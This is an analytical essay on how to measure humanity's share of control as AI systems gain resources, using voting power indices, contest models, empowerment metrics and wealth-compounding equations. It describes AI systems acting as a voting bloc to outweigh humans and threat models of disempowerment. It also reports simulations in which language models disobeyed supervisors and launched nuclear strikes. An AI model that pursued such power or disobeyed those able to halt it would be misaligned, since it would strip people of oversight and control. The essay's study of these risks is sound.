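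The true rates of actualized disempowerment are probably higher, because people who later regret a decision have little reason to return and tell the chatbot. The model's ratings are also less certain than they may appear. Over 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only when the human rating was "severe".

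These averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate. Someone more interested in control over people's lives than over their code would give the relationship conversations more weight and get a higher figure from the same data.

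Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. Newer Claude models came out around then, but the data can't show whether they were the cause. The people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have started to trust AI with more personal questions.

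Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Some of them may have wanted someone else to decide, which they are entitled to want. But if an AI company used such ratings to check whether its customers were still in charge, it would tend to mistake the conversations that most needed attention for successes.

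## How a share of resources becomes influence over outcomes

Suppose humans direct 60% of a country's resources and AI systems direct the other 40%. Humans might have all the influence over outcomes or only a third of it, depending on the rules and on who cooperates with whom, so they would not necessarily get their way in 60% of disputes. This is easiest to see at a shareholders' meeting, where resources buy votes directly.

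### Two ways to measure voting power

Ana owns 50 of a company's 100 shares, Ben owns 49 and Cleo owns 1. A motion needs 51 votes. Ana can pass it with Ben's help or with Cleo's, but Ben and Cleo together have only 50 votes and can't pass anything. Cleo therefore has the same influence over the vote with 1 share as Ben has with 49.

A voting power index puts a number on this. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, usually shortened to Banzhaf, starts from the decisive coalitions, which in this company are the groups with at least 51 votes. A member is critical if the group could no longer pass the motion without them. Voter *i*'s index is

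$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

where *η_i* is the number of decisive coalitions in which *i* is critical. Here there are three such coalitions. In Ana and Ben's, both are critical. In Ana and Cleo's, both are critical. When all three vote together only Ana is critical, because she could still win after losing either of the others. Ana is critical three times and Ben and Cleo once each, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

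In the Shapley-Shubik index, voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one whose arrival brings the total up to the quota, and each voter's index is the fraction of orders in which they are pivotal. Three people can arrive in six orders. Ben is pivotal only in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, and Cleo is pivotal only in the order Ana, Cleo, Ben. Ana is pivotal in the other four, so her index is 2/3, and Ben and Cleo have 1/6 each.

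The indices differ slightly on Ana's power but give Ben and Cleo equal power. A voter can also have votes but no power. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four districts with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes under majority rule. Any two of the first three districts have a majority, so the last district's 2 votes never change the result. Luxembourg was in this position in the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025).

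### One bloc among many small voters

AI systems might have the most influence as a bloc, a group that always acts together. Suppose one bloc holds a share *w* of the votes, less than half, and a very large number of small, independent voters hold the rest. A motion needs a majority to pass.

*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) explains how the Shapley-Shubik method works with a few large players and a mass of tiny ones. The small voters arrive in a steady stream, and the bloc is equally likely to arrive at any point in it. Just before it arrives, the votes already present are therefore equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 − *w*. The bloc is pivotal if that amount is between 1/2 − *w* and 1/2. This range has length *w*, so the bloc's power is

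$$\varphi = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A bloc with 20% of the votes has 25% of the power, one with a third of the votes has half the power, and one with 40% has two thirds.

If AI systems hold 40% of the votes and act together while humans vote independently, the humans hold 60% of the votes but only a third of the power. By the same formula, humans with 40% of the votes would have two thirds of the power if they acted together and the AI systems voted independently.

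Most real cases would fall between these extremes. The same method also works with more than one bloc. The table keeps the AI share at 40% and changes only who acts together.

| Who acts together | AI power | Human power |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 60% |
| All AI systems | 67% | 33% |
| All AI systems, and humans with half of the human votes | 44% | 56% |
| All humans | 0% | 100% |

In the third row, humans with 30% of all votes have formed a bloc. This cuts the AI bloc's power from 67% to 44%, but the organised humans have only 11% of the power. Most of the benefit goes to the unorganised humans, who also hold 30% of the votes but have 44% of the power, because the two blocs often cancel each other out and the unorganised humans' votes then decide the outcome.

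### Why Banzhaf gives the bloc almost everything

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices give very different results when one bloc faces many small voters. Petróczy calculated both for a bloc with 20% of the votes. The bloc has 48% of the Banzhaf power against 50 small voters, 74% against 100, and 99.9% against 300. Its Shapley-Shubik power stays close to 25% in all three cases.

The difference comes from how each index treats the small voters. Banzhaf counts every combination of votes equally, as if each person voted by tossing a coin. If 10,000 people toss coins, the proportion of heads is almost always between 48% and 52%. A bloc with 20% of the votes decides the result unless the small voters split more unevenly than 62.5% to 37.5%, which practically never happens. A small voter would matter only if the others almost exactly cancelled the bloc, which is also extremely unlikely.

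The bloc's Shapley-Shubik power equals its chance of deciding the vote if every split among the small voters, from 0% to 100% in favour, is equally likely. The bloc decides when between 37.5% and 62.5% of the small voters are in favour, a range of 25 percentage points, so its power is 25%. Choosing between the indices therefore means choosing an assumption about how people's votes are correlated.

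### Vetoes

A higher quota lets a smaller minority block decisions. The IMF gives each of its 191 members votes that depend mostly on its financial contribution, and the United States currently has 16.49% of them. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the most important ones, such as creating new reserve assets or expelling a member, need 85%. All the other members together have 83.51%, so the United States can block any of these decisions alone. Japan, with 6.14%, needs allies to do so. In general, a bloc has a veto if its share is greater than 1 minus the quota.

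Power indices can hide whether a country needs allies to block a decision. Petróczy finds that the United States has 23.26% of the Banzhaf power when the quota is 50%, but only 2.90% when it is 85%. Japan, China and Germany also have 2.90% at the 85% quota, although of the four only the United States has a veto. If countries voted by tossing coins, few coalitions would reach 85%, and most of those would barely reach it. Losing Germany would therefore defeat nearly all of them, while losing the United States would defeat all of them, a negligible difference in the index. Members' shares of power also always add up to 100%, however rarely they can pass anything. About half of all possible coalitions could pass a motion under a simple majority, but only 26% could at a quota of 58%.

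The American veto has practical effects. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase in members' contributions, according to the IMF. Lawder and Shalal reported that the increase still had not taken effect in April 2026 because the US Congress had not approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States has chosen to let its voting share fall over time while protecting its veto, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment.

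Under a rule like this, humans who controlled 16% of the votes and stayed united could block any major change that AI systems wanted. An AI bloc with 16% could also stop humans with 84% from changing the rules back, because a veto helps whichever side prefers the existing arrangement.

Rules can also protect people who have few resources. An amendment to the IMF's founding agreement needs the consent of three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The 77 smallest members together could therefore block an amendment with less than 7% of the votes. A constitution that required a majority of people as well as a majority of resources would give humans a veto however small their share of resources became, but only as long as everyone obeyed it.

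Votes can also lag far behind resources. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, yet China has only about 6% of the IMF's votes. Dissatisfaction with this gap is widely thought to have contributed to China's decision to set up its own development bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. AI systems that gained resources might likewise have little formal influence for years, or gain influence outside the institutions where humans hold the votes.

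### Contests without a quota

Wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying have no quota. Economists often model them with a contest function, which turns the resources that each side commits into its chance of winning. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side commits *a* and the other commits *b*, the first side's chance is

$$p = \frac{a^m}{a^m + b^m}$$

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that *p* can also mean the fraction of the prize that a side wins, if the sides can divide it. The exponent *m* describes how decisive an advantage in resources is. At *m* = 1, a side with 40% of the committed resources wins 40% of the time. At *m* = 2 it wins about 31% of the time (0.16 / 0.52), and at *m* = 5 about 12%. If *m* is very large, the bigger side practically always wins, as in the Lanchester equations of military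 combat. If *m* is below 1, the smaller side does better than its share, so at *m* = 0.5 the side with 40% of the resources wins 45% of the time.

The same 40% share could therefore give a side a fair amount of influence in a lobbying campaign but almost no chance of winning a war. Lobbyists who compete over a budget can each get some of it, which suggests a low *m*. For two armies fighting on open ground, *m* is probably higher. These are guesses, and nobody can say what *m* would be in a future conflict between humans and AI systems.

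Tullock's formula also assumes that only the ratio between the sides matters. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference matters:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(b-a)}}$$

Under the difference formula with *k* = 0.02, a side that commits 40 against 60 wins about 40% of the time, as it would under Tullock's formula with *m* = 1. If both sides grow tenfold, to 400 against 600, its chance is still 40% under Tullock's formula but less than 2% under the difference formula. If the difference formula is right, humans could keep a constant share of a growing economy and still become much less able to win a conflict.

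Under the difference formula, a side that doesn't fight can still keep part of the prize, whereas under Tullock's ratio formula it loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all. Hirshleifer considered total loss unrealistic, because a victor has to spend effort finding and taking what the loser owns. In one example of the difference formula, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66, and the second commits nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. He expected the ratio formula to suit battles under near-ideal conditions, with full information and no places to hide, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

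### When the weaker side gains

These calculations use the resources each side commits, which may be a small part of what it owns. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) argues that the poorer side often improves its position relative to the richer one because it has more reason to fight. The poorer side can gain more by taking some of the richer side's output than by producing a little more of its own, while the richer side gives up a lot of production when it moves resources into conflict. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. Hirshleifer used this to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

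A simple version of his model shows how strong the effect can be. People have 40 units of resources and AI systems have 60. Each side divides its units between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which Tullock's formula divides according to how many units each side put into fighting. Each side chooses the split that gives it the most income, taking the other's choice as given.

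At *m* = 1, each side's best choice is to spend 25 units on fighting. People produce 15, AI systems produce 35, and each side receives half of the 50 units in the pool. People start with 40% of the resources and end with 50% of the income, although fighting uses up half of all resources. Even at *m* = 5, people would receive about 45% of the income by putting all their resources into fighting, because the AI systems would still keep some of theirs for production. At *m* = 10, people would receive only about 28%.

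This result depends on people being free to move resources into conflict. They need food, heating and medicine, so they could not put all 40 units into fighting for long. AI systems need electricity and hardware, but might be able to cut back further or for longer. The model also gives a unit of human effort the same effect as a unit of machine effort. If AI systems were better at fighting or lobbying, the paradox could disappear at a much lower *m*.

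The model also describes only a single contest, but winners often gain an advantage in the next one. Mehlum and Moene (2006) argue in *Fighting Against the Odds* that the conclusions of such models reverse when the winner gains such an advantage, for example through control of the army and police. A contest may then be worth fighting hard over even if little income is at stake. Humans who judged each concession to AI systems only by what they immediately lose would tend to fight too little.

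### How well voting indices match real voting

The Banzhaf index assumes that people vote as if each were independently tossing a fair coin. Researchers can test this assumption because it implies that elections with more voters should be closer, with the typical percentage margin shrinking in proportion to the square root of the number of voters. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so its results should vary only about a sixth as much around an even split.

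Gelman and colleagues found that margins shrink more slowly as the number of voters grows than they would if votes were coin tosses. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. Coin tosses would give a power of −0.5, but the best fit to state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 was −0.16. The relationship was similarly weak in state legislative, congressional and European national elections. A single voter's chance of deciding an election was therefore roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, instead of 1/√*n*.

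They also tested why the assumption fails. They shifted each year's results so that the national vote was tied, then reassigned congressional districts to states at random. This removed the swings in opinion that move whole states, regions or the country together. The best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. This is good evidence that shared swings make the assumption fail.

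They criticize Banzhaf and similar indices but treat Shapley-Shubik separately, as a measure of how much a voter could gain from bargaining. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) also finds that the usual argument for giving districts votes in proportion to the square root of their population fails when people's votes depend on one another. It arrives at a rule based on the Shapley value instead.

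Still, this doesn't make 25% the right figure for a bloc with 20% of the votes, because the bloc's influence depends on how evenly the human voters are divided. If human support for proposals averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the bloc decides the result about 99% of the time, close to the Banzhaf answer. If support averages 70%, with the same standard deviation, the bloc decides only about 7% of the time, far below either index. A fairly small AI bloc could therefore settle most of the questions that divide people while having little effect on those where they broadly agree.

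Petróczy cites work by the economist Dennis Leech, who found that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's influence in real voting bodies with a few large shareholders and many small ones. This is a reason to treat *w*/(1 − *w*) as a cautious estimate of a large bloc's influence when the small voters are closely divided.

A laboratory experiment gives the indices more limited support. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, people with different numbers of votes bargained in online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power people turned out to have, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. This is evidence that power isn't proportional to votes even when people negotiate. But the experiment was designed to exclude other political influences, such as the friendships, ideologies and common interests that make some coalitions more likely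 than others, so it can't show that the indices work where those matter.

Which countries are likely to cooperate matters a good deal at the IMF. Petróczy describes research by Aleskerov and colleagues that judged this from regional proximity and economic and political ties. At high quotas, the research found the group of countries that the Netherlands represents more powerful than the United States, contrary to the standard indices. Anyone applying an index to humans and AI systems would also need to account for likely cooperation, but would have no voting history to draw on.

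### Whether AI systems would act as a bloc

AI systems could act as a bloc without conspiring. Copies of one model have the same training and may give similar answers to similar questions, even if they never communicate. A single update from the developer could also change how every copy behaves. If thousands of companies each used a separate agent to manage their shareholdings, and all the agents ran on the same model, those agents might vote the same way.

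Agents that faithfully follow different principals would tend to vote differently. A faithful agent working for a trade union should oppose one working for the employer, even if both run on the same model. A collection of intent-aligned agents would be about as divided as the people it served, so treating all AI systems as one bloc would greatly overstate their power. Agents from competing developers could also be divided because their models differ, although models trained on much the same text might still share many tendencies.

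A bloc can also be partly united, and modest disagreement among AI systems makes it much easier for humans to outvote them. Suppose AI systems hold 40% of the votes and all support a proposal. Humans can defeat it only if more than 50 of their 60 percentage points go against it, which is 83% of the human votes. If a quarter of the AI votes also go against it, those 10 points mean that humans need only a little more than 40 of their 60, or 67%.

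Researchers could measure how much AI agents act as a bloc before those agents hold many votes. They could have agents make the same decisions for principals with opposing interests and record how often the agents still chose alike. If 90% of the agents backed a merger that half of their principals opposed, the agents would be acting largely as a bloc. The researchers would have to repeat the test with agents that could communicate, because agents that disagree in isolation might still learn to coordinate.

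Humans also have reasons to organise against one another. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) measures a voter's power by how much her vote changes the probability of an outcome. Suppose nine people vote by tossing coins. Each has a 27% chance of deciding the result. If three of them form a bloc and all vote for whatever most of the bloc prefers, each member's chance rises to 39% and each outsider's falls to 16%. The outsiders then have a reason to form blocs too, but once all nine are in blocs of three, everyone's chance is 25%, slightly lower than at the start.

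If humans held more than half of the votes, a bloc of all humans could decide every majority vote. But people who disagree about taxes, religion and war would have to vote the same way, and each group could be tempted to leave and ally with AI systems that supported its position. An AI bloc with 40% of the votes would need human allies with just over 10% to win. It might find them easily, since a human group that small could expect to get something it badly wanted in return.

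## Whether one number can cover the economy, armed force, politics and culture

The formulas for votes and contests cover one arena at a time. Humans might hold every seat in a country's parliament while AI systems run most of its factories, and a single share of control would have to combine the two. Kulveit and colleagues analyse the economy, culture and the state separately. They treat armed force as part of the state, but it deserves its own figure because whoever controls it may be able to overturn results in the other arenas.

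### What the share means in each domain

In the economy, the human share is roughly the fraction of spending and investment that people could redirect. In politics, it is the fraction of binding public decisions that people settle, including decisions about which options to consider. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass laws but turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Counting votes would overstate the human share in that parliament, because people would cast every vote but might settle far fewer of the decisions.

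Culture is harder to measure because it shapes what people want. A human share of culture should measure something closer to how much people affect which songs, beliefs and habits spread. Someone who loves the songs an AI system writes for her may have little effect on what spreads next year, even though she directs her own listening by the usual test, because she gets what she wants and can stop at any time.

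Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that machines help to preserve. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile persona that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did much of the work of spreading the persona, so it would be hard to say what fraction of its persistence is due to machines.

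The volume of human cultural work is also a poor guide to human influence over culture. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make and distribute more elaborate work than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture could likewise flourish while its share of influence fell.

### Who can order, refuse or halt the use of force

Control of armed force includes the power to order its use, to refuse an order and to halt an operation that has begun, and different people can hold these powers. In the United States, for example, only the president can order a nuclear strike, but crews have to carry it out. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

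The chance that soldiers or police will refuse orders restrains even dictators, and automation would weaken that restraint. Suppose a leader tells 5,000 police officers to fire on a crowd, and the operation fails if 1,000 refuse, so he needs more than 4,000 to obey. If 50 operators with armed drones could do the same job, he would need only 50 willing officers, or 1% of the force.

That change would make the leader much more dangerous without lowering the human share of control, because he is human. Soldiers' refusal to obey affects the human share when an AI system gives the orders. As long as the system needs human soldiers, they can block what it does by refusing.

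The power to halt an operation depends on time and information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an American military strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that divides command into sensing, making sense and acting. AI is central to the middle stage, where it sorts and analyses information so that commanders can decide faster. A commander still gives the order, but she relies on software to follow the battle and may have no time to check its output if the pace increases. The strategy also aims to include nuclear command and communications, though that doesn't mean AI would decide whether to launch.

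The paper also reviews simulations in which language models played the leaders of countries. In the first set, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a later set with 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. These were role-playing exercises with models that companies have since replaced, so they can't show how often a deployed system would disobey, but they are a reason not to assume that a system will obey whoever has the authority to stop it.

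Armed forces also depend on people who never fire a weapon. An uncrewed aircraft needs someone to fuel, arm and repair it, so mechanics could ground a fleet within days by walking out. They would lose that power if machines took over maintenance and the making of spare parts. One could therefore estimate the human share of force by how long each unit could keep fighting if every human stopped cooperating. Most of today's units probably couldn't last long. The human share would be near zero only if people could neither command nor halt the forces and the forces could supply themselves.

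Outsiders would find this hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector could count a country's drones but couldn't tell whether their software would obey an order to turn back.

### Two worlds and three averages

Suppose researchers could measure the human share of control in all four domains of two hypothetical worlds. In world A, AI systems direct most of the economy and half of culture, but humans keep nearly all armed force. In world B, humans direct almost everything except armed force.

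| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Armed force | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Politics | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Culture | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **0.64** | **0.68** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.58** | **0.35** |
| **Minimum** | **0.30** | **0.02** |

Humans have more control in world B by the arithmetic mean and more in world A by the other two rules. (The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four shares.) Each rule contains an assumption about whether control in one domain can replace control in another.

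If the human shares in each domain are combined with the arithmetic mean, a gain in one domain can fully offset a loss in another. Losing 0.1 of armed force and gaining 0.1 of culture leaves the combined share unchanged, however little force humans have left. With the geometric mean, equal proportional changes cancel out, so doubling the share in one domain offsets halving it in another, and a zero in any domain makes the combined share zero. With the minimum, the combined share is the share in the weakest domain, and gains elsewhere can't raise it.

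All three belong to one family:

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here *s_i* is the human share in domain *i*. Setting *r* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and with lower values a high share in one domain makes up less for a low share in another. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, and the minimum as *r* falls without limit. World B scores higher only if *r* is above about 0.72, so its lead depends on treating the domains as close substitutes. It also depends on weighting them equally. Even with the arithmetic mean, world A moves ahead if the weight on armed force rises from 25% to more than about 28%.

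None of these rules fits armed force very well, because they treat substitution as equally easy in both directions. An army can seize factories, parliaments and broadcasters fairly quickly. Humans who own the factories could raise an army, but that takes years, and the existing army might stop them. In world B, humans may hold their 0.90 in the other domains only because nobody has used force to take it away.

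### What older indices got wrong

Political scientists have combined different kinds of power into one number for decades. The Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. An arithmetic mean of human shares would work in much the same way, with humans and AI systems in place of countries.

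The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that indices of this kind count a country's gross resources and ignore what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. By the composite index, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when most Chinese people were still poor. Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person as a rough measure of what a country has left after these expenses, and he found this a better guide to who had won past wars and disputes.

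The same criticism applies to a human share. Suppose people direct 30 of an economy's 100 units but need 20 of them for food, heating and medicine. AI systems direct the other 70 and need 20 for electricity and repairs. That leaves people with 10 units for influencing anything else and AI systems with 50, so people direct 30% of all resources but only 17% of spare ones. The lower figure is probably the right one for measuring influence, but a measure of whether people can live as they like should also count the 20 units they need.

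The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, had a problem closer to that of worlds A and B. It was an arithmetic mean, so a high income could fully make up for poor health. In 2010 the UN switched to the geometric mean to limit this. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula gave an extra year of life a far lower implicit value in poor countries than in rich ones, because when income is very low, a small rise in income can offset a large loss of health.

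World B shows how odd such trade-offs can be. The geometric mean would stay the same if the human share of armed force rose from 0.02 to 0.03 while the human share of politics fell from 0.90 to 0.60. Hardly anyone would give up a third of their control over politics to raise their share of armed force by one percentage point if they still couldn't command the army.

### When losses spread

Averages also treat the domains as independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss in one domain tends to spread to the others, partly because the ways domains influence each other work equally well for and against human interests. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Governments later restricted smoking and tobacco advertising anyway, so one domain can also correct another.

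Such corrections can create new problems, as when income from the state leaves citizens dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues give two more examples. If a state regulates AI-driven culture to protect its citizens, officials gain power over how those citizens understand the world. If citizens get more direct power over the state, the state becomes more vulnerable to whatever AI-driven culture has persuaded them to want. The pressure to hand more over to AI also applies in every domain, so human influence is probably weakening in the domain that is supposed to help.

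A simple model shows how spreading between domains affects the weights. Each year in this model, the human share in the economy, politics and culture moves a tenth of the way towards the human share of armed force, while force moves only a fiftieth of the way towards the average of the other three. World B settles at 0.17 in every domain and world A at 0.88. These are weighted averages of the starting shares, with armed force counting for five-sixths. If the speeds are reversed, so that force moves a tenth of the way each year and the other three move a fiftieth, armed force counts for only one-sixth, and world B settles at 0.75 and world A at 0.60.

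Fixed weights can therefore account for control spreading between domains if it spreads at a constant speed, but they have to reflect how strongly each domain affects the others. In practice the speed surely varies. Control of the army may have little effect on a routine budget but decide almost everything during a coup, so weights that suit a quiet year could be badly wrong in a crisis. The model is also more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues, because in it a high human share in one domain raises low shares elsewhere as readily as they lower it. If the incentives they describe reduce the human share in every domain, any average of today's shares will overstate the control humans will keep.

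### Measuring capacity directly

Another approach avoids dividing society into domains and measures how much an agent can do overall. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a quantity called empowerment:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

*A* is the agent's action and *S'* is the state of the world afterwards. *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that the resulting state reveals about the action. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, *p(a)*. Engineers call this maximum channel capacity and use it to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Someone with eight buttons that open eight different doors has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure counts potential influence, so she has those 3 bits even if she never presses a button. If all the buttons opened the same door, she would have none.

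Empowerment does not take into account what people want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a person has four possible goals and three turns. In one version, a robot lets her flip one of seven switches, or none, on each turn. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits, but the switches have no effect on any of her goals. In the other version, she can reach whichever goal she likes, but only 13 histories are possible, so her empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

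Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, include goals in their measure, which they write as POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

A goal *R* assigns a reward to every state of the world. *V\*_R(s)* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state *s*, when each step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, then averages over possible goals and rescales. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose one of two states and stay in it has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

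POWER is an average over possible goals, so it depends on which goals are included. If the only possible goal were to be in a dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues were studying what AI agents tend to do, so they could compare states across rearrangements of the rewards and see which state usually had higher POWER. A measure of human control would need an actual list of human goals. POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan, so it overstates what people can achieve.

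Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, allow for mistakes, habits and other people's behaviour. For each person *h* and possible goal *g*, they estimate the probability *V_h(g)* that she would achieve the goal if she pursued it. With the exponent they suggest, her power in bits is

$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^2$$

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person with four goals who would reach each one half the time has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options.

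They add up 2^(−*W_h*) across people and treat a larger total as worse. Two people with one bit each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses her only bit, she contributes 1 by herself, so no gain to the other person could make up for her loss. They then total the results over time, giving less weight to the distant future. A rule of this form, applied to the four domains, ranks worlds by the mean above with *r* = −1, which is 0.52 for world A and about 0.08 for world B.

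This protection weakens in larger groups, because large enough gains to two other people could outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows that protecting that bit against any gains to *k* others requires raising a parameter *ξ* until 2^*ξ* − 1 is at least *k*. The calculation above uses *ξ* = 1. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a value of about 33. Someone still has to decide how far one person's power can replace another's, just as they would for power in different domains.

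### Why nobody can compute these for a society

All three measures need a model of the world that lists its possible states, the available actions and the probability that each action leads to each state. A society described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute" even for a single agent, and researchers usually approximate it. Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 method in a small grid with one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This result is encouraging for an assistant's behaviour, but the test was far simpler than measuring a country. Their 2026 paper leaves methods for large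 models to future work.

Combining many people's empowerment into one number is also difficult, because what each person can do depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's, for example when the assistant controls a bottleneck that both people need. Two drivers may each be able to take the last parking space, but adding their options together would count that space twice.

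Even if calculated perfectly, these measures would not give the human share of control. They measure power-to, which can grow for everyone at once. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot doing research for people might make findings that only it can use, and so gain more power than they do. Human power in bits would then rise while the human share fell. There is also no obvious way to convert bits into a share. If humans have 10 bits and AI systems have 20, humans have a third of the bits but only about 0.1% of the options (2¹⁰ against 2²⁰).

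Some narrower measurements are feasible. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often users of a deployed AI system get what they were trying to get with how often they would have got it by chance. If users succeed 80% of the time and would succeed only 10% of the time by chance, their aims are clearly affecting the outcome. However, someone has to record what each user wanted, and the measurement covers only the recorded goals.

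### One number or several

A single number has some advantages. With 20 separate indicators, a government or company can nearly always find one that is improving and talk about that. One published total is harder to evade, and whoever calculates it has to state how much armed force matters compared with music. A total is also easier to follow from year to year.

But a single score can hide the fact people most need to know. A reader who knew only that world B scored 0.68 wouldn't know that humans there had lost control of the army. Whether a change looks like progress can also depend on the formula. Suppose the human share of the economy in world A rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and the share of armed force falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The arithmetic mean stays the same, while the geometric mean and the minimum go up. Anyone who thinks that armed force protects everything else would call the change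 a loss.

Researchers should report the four shares separately before giving a total, which is most useful when the choice of formula doesn't change the conclusion. If all four shares fall in the same year, every mean in the family falls too, so researchers can conclude that humans have lost some control without settling the weights. If some shares rise and others fall, researchers can calculate the total under several values of *r* and several sets of weights, and report a direction only if all the results agree. For armed force, a separate minimum makes more sense than any average. A country could decide that people must be able to halt at least 95% of its forces, whatever happens to the other three shares.

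## Whether owning capital would keep the human share stable

Humans own almost all capital today. If they still owned it after machines had taken over most work, they would receive most of the economy's income even with a labour share near zero, as the people of Arden do. Owning a resource isn't the same as directing it, but people who owned little would find it hard to direct much, so it matters whether human ownership would last.

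### How a small gap compounds

Suppose humans own wealth *H* and AI systems hold wealth *A* of their own. If the two grow at steady rates *g_H* and *g_A*, the ratio between them after *t* years is

$$\frac{H(t)}{A(t)} = \frac{H(0)}{A(0)}\,e^{-(g_A-g_H)\,t}$$

If humans start with 99% of all wealth, the ratio of human to AI wealth starts at 99. The number of years until the two are equal is ln 99, or about 4.6, divided by the gap in annual growth rates. A gap of 4 percentage points makes them equal in about 115 years, and a gap of 20 points in about 23.

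The decline is easy to miss at first. With the 4-point gap, humans still own 93% after 50 years and 64% after 100, but only 20% after 150. Starting from 99.99% instead of 99% only doubles the time until AI owns half. If humans start with exactly 100%, there is no AI wealth to grow until some wealth leaves human ownership.

That flow is called value leakage. Suppose human and AI wealth grow at the same rate, but 2% of human wealth leaks to AI systems each year. The human share then halves in about 35 years, even if the AI systems start with nothing.

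Consumption, taxes and gifts complete the picture:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = (r_H - c - \lambda)H + \tau A \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = (r_A - \tau)A + \lambda H$$

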